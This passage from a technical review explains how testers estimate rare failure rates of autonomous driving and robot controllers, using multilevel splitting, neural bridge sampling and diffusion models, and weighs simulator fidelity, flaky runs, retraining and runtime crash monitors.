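For example, a tester runs 1,000 random scenarios and sorts them by the smallest time to collision. The most dangerous tenth fall below, say, 4 seconds. The method discards the other 900 and replaces them with copies of the 100 survivors. It then makes small random changes to the copies, runs them again, and rejects any change that takes a scenario back above 4 seconds. The new set of 1,000 represents traffic in which the time to collision has already fallen below 4 seconds. A tenth of these might fall below 2 seconds, and so on:

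| Step | Level reached | Share of the current set below it | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 s | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 s | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.1 s (failure) | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The changes must not make the set of scenarios less realistic, so if a change would make a scenario half as likely under the base distribution, the method accepts it only half the time. This rule is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by taking many small random steps.

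With ten small changes per copy in each of the four rounds of copying, this example takes 37,000 runs. If the copies behaved like independent draws, the relative error would be about 21 percent. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 2.2 million runs to reach the same error. But copies of the same survivor resemble each other, so the real error is larger. The method can also miss a whole kind of failure if none of its early scenarios lead towards it.

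Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method both need a graded safety measure to rank safe runs. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the controller failed, and they said this was why they did not compare their predictor with either method.

### A driver-assistance system on a simulated motorway

Norden and colleagues used multilevel splitting to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. When they tested it in 2019, OpenPilot used neural networks to locate lanes and vehicles in camera images and a separate planning module to choose the path, so it was not an end-to-end controller. They treated the whole system as a black box, although they had to adapt the software to run with CARLA.

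Each simulation placed OpenPilot among five other vehicles on a motorway for up to ten seconds. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include very near misses as well as crashes. OpenPilot failed in about 1 of every 10,000 runs. At about 20 metres per second, a full ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this rate is about one failure per 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles) of simulated driving.

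Norden and colleagues checked their splitting method against about 160,000 random runs. At a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference rate has a relative error of about 25 percent. For the same number of runs, splitting had up to ten times less variance than naive Monte Carlo, but naive Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000.

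They then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a network that turns random numbers from a bell curve into samples that resemble its training data. Testers can calculate exactly how likely the flow is to produce any given sample, so they can use it as the proposal in importance sampling. The flow produced about 1,000 times as many failures as random testing and reduced the variance about 100-fold. This comparison gave naive Monte Carlo extra runs to match the computing effort of building the proposal, unlike the one by O'Kelly and colleagues.

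The failures fell into four groups, combining either direct sunlight or heavy rain with either a small or a large difference in speed between the vehicles. Rain failures were typically about twice as likely as sunlight failures under the base distribution. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision networks correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planning module did not allow enough for this uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car. Testing the vision and planning modules separately might have missed this problem, because neither failed completely on its own.

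The estimate of one failure per 1,250 miles applies to the simulation, not to OpenPilot on real roads. The simulation had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, and no human driver to take over. Owners had already driven more than 10 million miles with the system, which would mean about 8,000 failures at the simulated rate, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Radar and attentive drivers may explain much of the difference, and the simulated traffic may also have been more dangerous than real traffic.

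### Two racing networks with similar averages

Sinha and colleagues tested two image-based networks on CarRacing, a game in which a car follows a randomly generated track. The networks differ in design but earn almost the same average reward, and the difference is tiny compared with the spread between runs:

| Network | Average reward | Standard deviation | Share of runs with a reward of 150 or less |
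|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgentRacer | 903 | 49 | about 0.000025 |
| WorldModelRacer | 899 | 46 | about 0.0000095 |

A run counts as a failure here if its reward is 150 or less, whether or not the car leaves the track. The network with the slightly higher average reward fails about 2.6 times as often as the other. These rates come from 2 million random runs of each network, some of which took up to a minute. That many runs would contain about 50 failures for the network with the higher average and 19 for the other, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

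Sinha and colleagues wanted a method that could reveal this difference with 50,000 to 100,000 runs. At that budget, naive Monte Carlo would expect at most three failures for either network. Their method, neural bridge sampling, works like multilevel splitting but replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. It samples scenarios in proportion to

p(x) × exp(−β × max(f(x) − γ, 0))

where f(x) is the safety measure (here the reward) and γ is the failure threshold of 150. With β at zero, this is the base distribution. With β at 0.01, a track on which the network earns 900 keeps only 0.06 percent of its ordinary weight, a track with a reward of 400 keeps 8 percent, and a failing track keeps all of it. As the method raises β in steps, failures make up more and more of the samples. At each step, it estimates how much the total weight has shrunk, and it multiplies these factors together to obtain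 the failure rate.

These estimates are accurate only if the distributions before and after each step overlap. The method therefore uses normalizing flows to map both onto similar bell curves. The "neural" in its name refers to these flows.

The method also uses gradients, which measure how the reward would change with each of the 24 numbers that describe the track, to decide how to change a scenario. CarRacing does not provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues computed them from a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the reward fitted to earlier runs. This keeps the test black-box, but the accuracy of the gradients depends on the surrogate.

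Across ten trials, the relative error of neural bridge sampling was about 48 percent for AttentionAgentRacer and 35 percent for WorldModelRacer. Naive Monte Carlo had errors of about 100 percent with the same budget, and multilevel splitting was barely better. On the MountainCar problem described earlier, splitting was less accurate than naive Monte Carlo. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the irregular shape of the failure region.

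The new method is clearly the best of these, but one trial is not enough to tell reliably which network is safer. With errors of 48 and 35 percent, the difference between the two rates is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Averaging all ten trials raises this ratio to about four but takes ten times as much testing.

A Gaussian process, the type of surrogate that Sinha and colleagues used, also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Bayesian safety validation uses these estimates to choose where to test. It fits the surrogate to the results so far, runs the next scenario where the outcome is uncertain or a failure seems likely, and finally computes the failure rate from the surrogate. The method suits slow simulators and scenarios with few variables. With hundreds of variables, the surrogate would have to extrapolate to regions far from any completed run.

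### Generating failures with diffusion models

Simple proposals can fail when a controller has several unrelated weaknesses. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit two separate groups of failures without also covering the safe scenarios between them. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances from random noise and a target value for the safety measure. In each round, the method runs the generated disturbances in the simulator and retrains the model on the more dangerous ones, until the model can produce failures.

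They compared this with the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing, giving each 100,000 runs on the two hardest tasks. One was a lunar lander with errors in its position readings. The other was a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground, with disturbances made up of 1,200 numbers. Coverage is the share of known failures that have at least one generated failure close to them:

| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: coverage |
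|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

Under ordinary conditions, the lander fails only about once in 1.8 million runs. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often but covered only 3 percent of the known failures, because it searches for a single likely failure. An estimate that used this method as a proposal would almost certainly miss most of the failure rate.

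The diffusion model generates failures but does not measure how common they are. Estimating the failure rate with importance sampling would require the exact probability of the model producing each sample, which is harder to calculate for a diffusion model than for a normalizing flow. Delecki and colleagues mention that diffusion models could provide these probabilities, but they do not estimate a failure rate. Their controllers also follow hand-written rules, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a neural network with less regular weaknesses.

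A later paper, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), used a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that cause collisions and compared it with the cross-entropy method. Up to 21 percent of the model's samples led to a collision, and it produced collisions more often than the cross-entropy method in all but one driving scenario. In that scenario, the cross-entropy method generated too many examples of a rare kind of failure and too few of the common ones.

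### Frequency or existence

O'Kelly, Norden, Sinha and their colleagues all argue that the frequency of failures matters more than their existence. Since no driving controller can avoid every crash, finding a failure doesn't distinguish a good controller from a bad one. Engineers can use frequency to tell them apart and to decide which failures to fix first. O'Kelly and colleagues add that this avoids arguments about blame, because an absurd crash is so improbable that it counts for little even without a special rule to exclude it.

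In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) object that a failure rate does not show which situations lead to failure. They propose mapping the set of situations from which a system almost always stays safe, so that an operator would know where not to use a controller. Importance sampling partly addresses their objection because it produces a collection of failures along with the rate, as the sunlight and rain groups for OpenPilot show.

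A more serious objection is that the estimate inherits every error in the base distribution. In the worked case, the weight of 0.02 depends on the assumption that 1 percent of tracks are sharp. Suppose the tester has run the 1,000 tests and found 50 crashes. If the share of sharp tracks is different in reality, the controller and the crashes stay the same, but the failure rate changes:

| True share of sharp tracks | Correct weight | Failure rate |
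|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% (assumed) | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3% | 0.06 | 1 in 333 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1 in 200 |

The statistical error in this test was 14 percent, but a wrong assumption about the tracks can change the estimate by a factor of three or more. More runs would reduce only the statistical error, so if that assumption is wrong, they would make the tester more confident in an incorrect estimate.

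Errors in the base distribution can also multiply. If a crash needs three independent conditions and the distribution makes each one half as likely as it really is, the estimated crash rate is one eighth of the true rate. Treating related conditions as independent causes a similar error. If it rains 5 percent of the time and the driver ahead brakes hard 2 percent of the time, assuming independence means both happen together 0.1 percent of the time. If hard braking is three times as common in rain as it is overall, the true figure is 0.3 percent.

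The base distribution may exclude some events altogether. In the motorway tests by O'Kelly and colleagues, it starts every vehicle at between 10 and 20 metres per second, so a run can't begin with a stationary queue ahead. The estimate therefore leaves out any failure that requires one, however many runs the tester adds.

Which of two controllers is safer can also depend on how common each type of track is. Suppose controller A crashes only on sharp tracks, at a rate of 10 percent, and controller B crashes only on wet tracks, at a rate of 5 percent. If 1 percent of tracks are sharp and 3 percent are wet, A is safer, with an overall failure rate of 0.1 percent against B's 0.15 percent. If only 1 percent are wet, B's rate falls to 0.05 percent and B is safer.

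O'Kelly and colleagues reply that their method still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when the base distribution is inaccurate. That is true, but it supports using the method to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions could lead to overconfidence, and point to methods for finding the worst failure rate over a range of plausible distributions. In the worked case, a tester who believes that between 0.5 and 3 percent of tracks are sharp would report a failure rate of up to 1 in 333. Calculating this requires no new runs, because only the weights change.

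Recorded data can narrow the range, but measuring how often rare conditions occur takes a lot of it. By the same formula as for failures, measuring a share of 1 percent to within 10 percent takes about 9,900 randomly chosen recordings, and measuring a condition that occurs once in a million recordings takes about 100 million. Importance sampling cannot reduce these numbers, because it relies on making rare events more common, which a tester can do in a simulator but not on the road.

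## How far simulator results can be trusted

A failure-rate estimate can be wrong even when the base distribution is right, because the simulator may get the outcomes of individual runs wrong. False alarms, which fail in the simulator but would have gone well on the road, waste engineers' time. Missed failures, which pass in the simulator but would have failed on the road, are worse because nobody investigates them.

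When failures are rare, a simulator needs a very low false-alarm rate for most of the failures it reports to be real. Suppose a controller would fail in 100 of a million real scenarios, and the simulator reproduces 70 of these failures but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 safe scenarios. It reports about 170 failures, of which about 100 are false alarms, even though it classifies 99.99 percent of scenarios correctly.

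Such errors can come from wrong physics, unrealistic images or simulated road users who behave unlike real ones. A simulator can also give different results when a tester runs the same scenario twice.

### A model car on a real and a simulated track

*Mind the Gap!* compares simulated and physical tests of a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric model car. The track was 11 metres long and about half a metre wide, with no traffic, and the car drove at up to 5 kilometres per hour. The team built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's. They trained three designs of steering network, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 physical laps. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving their track.

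In these laps, the steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the real track, but the car's position across the track did, so comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem accurate. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. The team suggests this is because real images are noisier and a real car takes time to respond to a command, a delay the simulator leaves out.

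The team then degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 settings, each tested for one lap in the simulator and one on the real track. Each lap received a severity score based on how badly and how early the car left the track. The simulated and real scores matched in 58 percent of settings, while the real result was worse in 27 percent and the simulated result was worse in 15 percent.

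The published counts also allow a comparison of passes and failures. It is approximate, because two of the tables differ by a couple of runs:

| | Passed on the real track | Failed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the simulator | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in the simulator | 18 | 181 |

The simulator and the real track gave the same verdict in about 85 percent of settings. Chance alone would give about 59 percent agreement, because most settings led to failure on both tracks. Only 9 percent of the simulated failures were passes on the real track, but 29 percent of the simulated passes were failures there. Simulated failures were therefore much more reliable than simulated passes. The simulator predicted real-track results especially poorly for changes to brightness, contrast and colour saturation, where the networks passed 18 of 45 tests in the simulator and only 7 on the real track.

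Adversarial images gave the opposite result. The team used the networks' weights to compute a fixed pattern that pushes the steering to one side, and tested it in 36 settings. The networks failed in 32 settings in the simulator and 22 on the real track. No setting gave a worse result on the track than in the simulator, so ten of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms. The team attributes the difference to noise in real images, which disrupts the pattern. The pixel changes that Julian and colleagues computed for the taxiing Cessna may overstate the danger for the same reason.

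To find the missed failures, the team ran each network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the steering varied. Of the 86 settings that passed in simulation, 42 had above-median variation, and these included 21 of the 25 missed failures. A random choice of 42 would have included about 12. The team estimates that skipping the other 44 physical tests would save about 13 hours, but at their stated five minutes per test it would save less than four. The method requires access to the network's internals, so a strict black-box tester could not use it.

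These comparisons do not isolate the simulator's errors, because the simulated and physical tests used networks with different weights. The team also ran each setting only once on each track, so some of the disagreement may be variation between runs.

### Runs that do not repeat

Repeating the same test in a simulator can give different results. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran an end-to-end driving network, TransFuser++, ten times in each of 128 CARLA scenarios. They froze the network's weights and controlled its randomness, so they attribute any differences between runs to the simulator. In 31.3 percent of the scenarios, the number of violations changed between runs. In one of these, the network's car met a red car at a four-way stop. It passed safely in one run, collided in another and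 got stuck in a third. In a fourth it got stuck, then tried to drive on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The 31.3 percent includes scenarios in which the car had, for example, two collisions in one run and three in another, so the share that switched between passing and failing may be lower. Osikowicz and colleagues found no changes between runs in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, but a simulator can produce consistent results that are wrong.

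*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists image rendering, physics calculations and concurrency, in which parts of a program run at the same time, as causes of such variation. A tester may also not know what a run contained. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it managed to place.

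In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated random tests in five setups that used the CARLA or BeamNG driving simulator. Between 1 and 74 percent of tests passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the setup and the requirement. Results varied least in the setup that tested only lane keeping. Transfuser, an end-to-end network, gave less consistent results than Pylot, a driving system with separate modules. In one scenario, CARLA's hand-written driver drove normally in the first run, but in the fifth it left the road, entered a car park and hit a building.

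Amini and colleagues also compared random testing that runs each scenario once with a version that repeats each scenario and keeps the worst result. Repetition exposed between 12 and 888 more failures. The repeated version was very unlikely to find fewer, because it uses several times as many runs and counts a scenario as failed if any run fails. The result still matters for ranking search methods, because a crash count can depend heavily on how often the tester repeats each scenario.

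If a scenario ends in a crash 20 percent of the time, a single run will probably miss the crash, while ten runs have an 89 percent chance of finding it. Because repeating every test ten times takes a lot of simulation time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise unstable tests from a single run. Only those tests then need repeating. On three setups, the classifiers had F1 scores of 82 to 96 percent (F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unstable tests found). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) takes the simpler approach of discarding unstable tests, which made up 1 to 5 percent of its data. This makes the results more consistent, but it may remove scenarios in which the controller is close to failing.

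Variation between runs of the same scenario does the least harm to naive Monte Carlo, which needs only an average over many runs. It does more harm to adaptive stress testing, which relies on replayed disturbances having the same effect every time. It also weakens Kang and colleagues' check with a second driver, because if Roach crashes in a scenario that CaRL completes, Roach might also have completed it on a second attempt.

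### Comparing two simulators

A tester can repeat a scenario in a different simulator, hoping that the two have different errors. The results can differ a lot. In a 2021 study by Borg and colleagues, a pedestrian-detection system gave inconsistent results in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) use disagreement between simulators to filter out false alarms. They tested the same three network designs as *Mind the Gap!* on empty, winding roads in BeamNG and Udacity, which calculate a car's movement in different ways. They grouped the roads by features such as the number of curves and the sharpest bend, computed the share of failures in each group for each simulator, and multiplied the two shares. For one group of roads with three curves, a network failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the product was zero, which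 correctly predicted that the network would not fail on those roads in the reference test.

That reference was the Donkey Car simulator. Biagiola and colleagues call it a digital twin, a simulator that copies one specific vehicle. The table shows how closely the predicted failure shares correlated with those in the digital twin, where 1 would be a perfect match. Half of the networks used plain simulated images, and the other half used images that a generative network had made to look like photographs:

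| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| DAVE-2 | Photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The pair did better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases. Its average correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity, so a tester who knew that BeamNG was the better simulator would have gained little by adding Udacity. Using the pair mainly helps testers who don't know which of their simulators is worse.

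Counting a failure only when both simulators report it also misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator detects 80 percent of real failures and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of safe scenarios, and their errors are independent. Requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 1 percent of safe scenarios but detects only 64 percent of real failures. Counting a failure when either simulator reports one detects 96 percent of real failures but raises false alarms in 19 percent of safe scenarios. For a safety test, it may be better to investigate disagreements than to discard them.

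It is also uncertain how far these results apply to a physical car. Biagiola and colleagues defend the digital twin as realistic because an earlier paper, *Mind the Gap!*, found that its steering angles matched those of the physical car. But *Mind the Gap!* also found that the car's position did not match, and warned against relying on steering alone.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) combines the results of several simulators during the search. This can steer the search away from failures that occur in only one simulator, instead of filtering them out at the end.

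### Cheap searches with expensive checks

Detailed simulators are slow, so a tester can search for failures in a crude, fast simulator and check the results in a detailed one. Simply replaying a crash there often isn't enough, because a small difference in timing may let the car stop just short of a pedestrian.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* uses the backward algorithm to adapt a crash that adaptive stress testing found in a crude simulator to a detailed one. The method replays the crash's disturbances in the detailed simulator and begins training a new adversary ten steps before the end, when the car and pedestrian are already close. Once the adversary can cause a failure from there, training restarts four steps earlier, and so on back to the beginning of the run. The adversary doesn't have to copy the original disturbances. For example, if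 the car brakes sooner in the detailed simulator, the adversary can learn to make the pedestrian step out later.

Some crashes occur only because the crude simulator is inaccurate. The method drops a candidate after moving the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure. This usually takes little computation because the early attempts cover only the last few moments of the run.

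The team used a pedestrian crossing and hand-written driving rules like those in the earlier crossing tests. They created four pairs of simulators, each with a different simplification in the crude one. The table compares a direct search in the detailed simulator with the backward algorithm:

| Simplification in the crude simulator | Direct search: detailed steps | Backward algorithm: detailed steps | Backward algorithm: crude steps |
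|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The backward algorithm needed 4.7 to 44.1 percent as many detailed steps. Whether this saves time depends on how fast the crude simulator is. In the third row, the algorithm saved 26,200 detailed steps but used 112,000 crude ones, so it saves time only if the crude simulator runs more than four times as fast. In the last row, it would save time even if both simulators ran at the same speed.

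Reusing the adversary from the crude simulator cut the number of steps in the detailed simulator to 15,230, 2,840 and 2,750 in the first three tests. Reuse wasn't possible in the fourth test because the two simulators needed different kinds of disturbance. In some cases, though, a reused adversary never found a failure and a new one did. The team suggests that the reused adversary's behaviour may have become too fixed for it to explore, and recommends trying a reused adversary first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

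The team also ran the method on DriveSim, a detailed simulator from Nvidia. The method found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days, although the team did not run one in DriveSim.

The method can miss failures that have no close counterpart in the crude simulator. If that simulator has no laser scanner, for example, a search there will not reveal a crash that begins with a false laser reading. The team accepts this risk when the aim is to find a likely and instructive failure, but warns that the method could seriously underestimate the failure rate.

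Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass information in both directions between a crude simulator and a detailed one. Their adversary counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, and treats the result as known once it has tried the action often enough. After a run of familiar situations in the crude simulator, it moves to the detailed one. If it then keeps meeting unfamiliar situations, it returns to the crude simulator to explore with less computation, carrying over what it has learned. At the end, the method checks every failure against the detailed simulator and rejects any that could not happen there.

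Early in the search, this method found up to six times as many failures per sample as searching in the detailed simulator alone. The advantage disappeared once both methods had learned the task. Beard and Baheri also reduced the reward for routes that the adversary already knew well, which increased the number of failures found by up to about 15 percent.

In the test, the adversary chased a simple rule-following agent around a grid of only 16 squares. The crude simulator differed only in leaving out the effect of puddles, where an attempted move usually fails. Two positions on this grid give 256 combinations, which the adversary can go through one by one, but it could not do this with Roach's CARLA scenarios. Beard and Baheri acknowledge that the method handles only discrete, countable situations and needs a more efficient planner for larger problems.

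In both methods, the tester decides in advance what the crude simulator leaves out. *SAVME* (2023) instead learns what to leave out by adjusting the simulator's settings as it searches for scenarios in which the controller is likely to fail. It uses results from a detailed simulator as the reference.

### Other road users and recorded drives

None of these measurements shows how realistic simulated traffic is. The model car and the cars in the two-simulator study each drove alone, and the pedestrians in Amini and colleagues' tests stood still on the pavement. Unrealistic traffic can cause both kinds of error. A controller that pulls out too early will pass if simulated drivers always give way, and one that merges normally may crash if they never react.

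Traffic replayed from a recorded drive is realistic only while the controller does what the original driver did. If the controller brakes earlier, the recorded car behind doesn't react and runs into it, which may be a false alarm. The recorded camera images also stop matching the car's position once it leaves the original path.

A simulator rebuilt from recordings has to generate views that no camera captured. *Mind the Gap!* mentions SurfelGAN, a Waymo technique that generates realistic sensor data without manual modelling of the surroundings. Building a full digital twin is much more work. Biagiola and colleagues write that it can take up to five years, and name Waymo, Waabi and Wayve among the companies that have one.

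More realistic images don't necessarily make a simulator better at predicting failures. In Biagiola and colleagues' study, the average correlation for the pair of simulators was 0.66 with plain simulated images and 0.44 with photo-like ones. This may be partly because the networks trained on photo-like images drove better, leaving fewer failures to predict. They completed 95 percent of a set of test roads, compared with 69 percent for the others.

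A learned video world model replaces the graphics and physics with one network, which predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the controller's action. The network uses each predicted image to make the next prediction, so small errors can build up, as they do in a controller. Such a model could match real trials in ordinary driving and still be wrong about a rare failure. If its training data contained few skids, it might produce a convincing video of a skid in which the car stops far too soon. The image generator in the runway proof had a similar limit.

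To measure this weakness, a tester could train the model without the recordings of one kind of event, such as skidding on ice, and then compare its predictions with those recordings. A good result would support using the model for that kind of event, but not for one that nobody has recorded.

### Official requirements

*Mind the Gap!* notes that standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the US road safety agency NHTSA call for field tests alongside simulation. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, also requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that it is credible. The regulation and the United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving list the same five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training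 its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. For the last property, a manufacturer has to show that the simulation suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, so good agreement between simulation and reality on an 11-metre track without traffic would be weak evidence for a motorway.

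## Using failures to retrain and monitor controllers

A collection of failures has two main uses. Engineers can add the failing scenarios to the controller's training, or use them to train a second program, called a runtime monitor, to recognise danger while the controller is driving.

### Alternating training and testing

Dagdanov and colleagues retrained their car-following network using scenarios from its tests. They first trained it for 300,000 steps on scenarios drawn evenly from the permitted ranges, then ran 8,192 test scenarios and stored them all in a library. Keeping the network's weights, they trained it for another 300,000 steps, starting half of the new runs from fresh random scenarios and half from the library. They repeated this until the network had completed four rounds of training.

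Training draws more on the library's recent tests, which reflect the network's current mistakes. In the last round, the library holds three sets of scenarios. By the published formula, these supply about 8, 17 and 25 percent of the training runs, from oldest to newest.

Dagdanov and colleagues compared five ways to choose the test scenarios. They report that collisions in evenly drawn scenarios fell after each round, but they plot the numbers only as a share of the collisions before retraining. A fall by half could therefore mean from 10 percent of runs to 5, or from 0.1 percent to 0.05. They give actual counts only for the final networks, in 1,000 dangerous scenarios where the time to collision fell below 5 seconds:

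| How the tester chose scenarios for the library | Collisions in 1,000 dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced grid | 328 ± 21 |
| Random (naive Monte Carlo) | 182 ± 15 |
| Bayesian optimization | 137 ± 17 |
| Cross-entropy method | 105 ± 25 |
| Multilevel splitting | 27 ± 12 |

The second row is a rough control, because a library of random scenarios adds training without a deliberate search for danger. Training with multilevel splitting led to about a seventh as many collisions, so the choice of scenarios seems to matter a lot. However, the 1,000 test scenarios came from the last three methods in the table, which gave the networks trained with those methods an advantage. The ± figures come from repeating the test with different random seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

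The Intelligent Driver Model, the standard car-following formula, completed all 1,000 scenarios without a collision, so every collision in the table was avoidable. Even the best retrained network crashed in about 3 percent of the scenarios.

### Repairing a walking robot

Kang and colleagues tested whether they could repair a controller using the crashes their fuzzing methods found. They used BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, because training for the same experiment in CARLA would have taken more than a month.

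For each method, they collected the crashes from 12 hours of testing and split them into single steps. They mixed 10,000 of these crash steps with 90,000 steps from the robot's original training, and gave each crash step ten times the weight of an ordinary one. Crash steps therefore made up about 53 percent of the examples during retraining. They then tested each retrained controller for another 12 hours with the method that had found its crashes, and with the other five methods.

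As a separate check, they ran each repaired controller on 1,000 random scenarios, 16 of which the original controller had failed. The last two columns of the table follow from the published failure and regression rates, if both are shares of those 1,000 scenarios:

| Source of the training crashes | Crashes found by the same method | Crashes found by random testing | Old failures fixed | New failures |
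|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | 12 | 15 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 12 | 9 |
| Diffusion model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 14 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 14 | 14 |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 10 | 20 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 12 | 13 |

When each method tested the controller repaired with its own crashes, quality-diversity search had the largest gain, 41.5 percent, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the variety of its crashes. But quality-diversity search also found 51 to 80 percent fewer crashes in four of the five controllers repaired with other methods' crashes. Its crash count seems to fall easily after almost any retraining, so the 41.5 percent gain is weak evidence of the value of its crashes. CureFuzz's crash count, by contrast, barely changes with the controller. It found between 785 and 804 crashes in each of the six repaired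 controllers, while random testing found between 3,629 and 6,502.

SeqDivFuzz seems to have supplied the most useful crashes for retraining. Only the repair based on its crashes lowered the crash count under all six methods, by 2 to 80 percent. SeqDivFuzz had found just 85 crashes, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues suggest that discarding repetitive runs left it with more informative examples.

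That is plausible, but their own measures of variety don't predict which crashes help. Random testing's crashes fell into 15.8 clusters of behaviour on average, almost as many as the 16.4 for quality-diversity search. SeqDivFuzz's crashes showed little variety of behaviour but had the most varied starting conditions. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes only the variety of the crashes.

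### Why the old failure rate no longer applies

The repairs mostly replaced old failures with new ones. Each repaired controller passed 10 to 14 of the 16 scenarios that the original had failed, but failed 9 to 20 of the 984 that the original had passed. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation, if a controller doesn't always get the same result in the same scenario. Rerunning the original controller would show how many.

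Such regressions can happen because each weight affects the network's response to many situations. The old controller's failure rate therefore does not apply to the retrained one, and the count of failure-free runs restarts from zero.

A regression test of 1,000 random runs will probably miss a rare new fault, and it is too short to compare even common failures reliably. The controller repaired using crashes from random testing failed 26 of the 1,000 scenarios, up from 16, but 12 hours of random testing found 8 percent fewer crashes in it than in the original. The 12-hour test is more reliable because it found thousands of crashes, provided that it completed a similar number of runs before and after the repair.

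Testing a retrained controller with the same search that supplied its training cases tends to overstate the improvement. Suppose sharp bends cause a fifth of a controller's failures, and a search finds only those. If retraining removes nine-tenths of them, the same search will find 90 percent fewer crashes, but the overall failure rate will fall by only 18 percent, or less if new failures appear elsewhere. In the results for quality-diversity search, random testing even found more crashes after the repair than before. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping some random scenarios out of training and adding a search that supplied none of the training cases.

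### Training a monitor to recognise danger

To build a runtime monitor, a tester can record many runs, label each one as safe or failed, and train a classifier to tell them apart. During operation, the classifier reads the latest observations and actions. If it predicts a failure, the system can brake or hand control to a person.

Kang and colleagues trained such classifiers on BipedalWalker. They took the last 25 steps of each crash and a random 25-step stretch of each successful run. Their data set had 3,000 recordings, 30 percent of them crashes. They trained one classifier on the crashes from each of the six methods and tested it on the crashes from all six, which gives 36 combinations. Accuracy was above 95 percent in 27 of them and never below 93 percent. The false alarm rate on safe recordings was usually below 1 percent and at most 5.2 percent.

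A classifier can have high accuracy and still miss many crashes. The lowest accuracy, 93.2 percent, came from a classifier trained on crashes found by random testing and tested on crashes found by CureFuzz. Only 0.24 percent of the safe recordings caused an alarm, so almost all the errors were missed crashes. If 30 percent of the test recordings were crashes, the classifier missed about 22 percent of the crashes.

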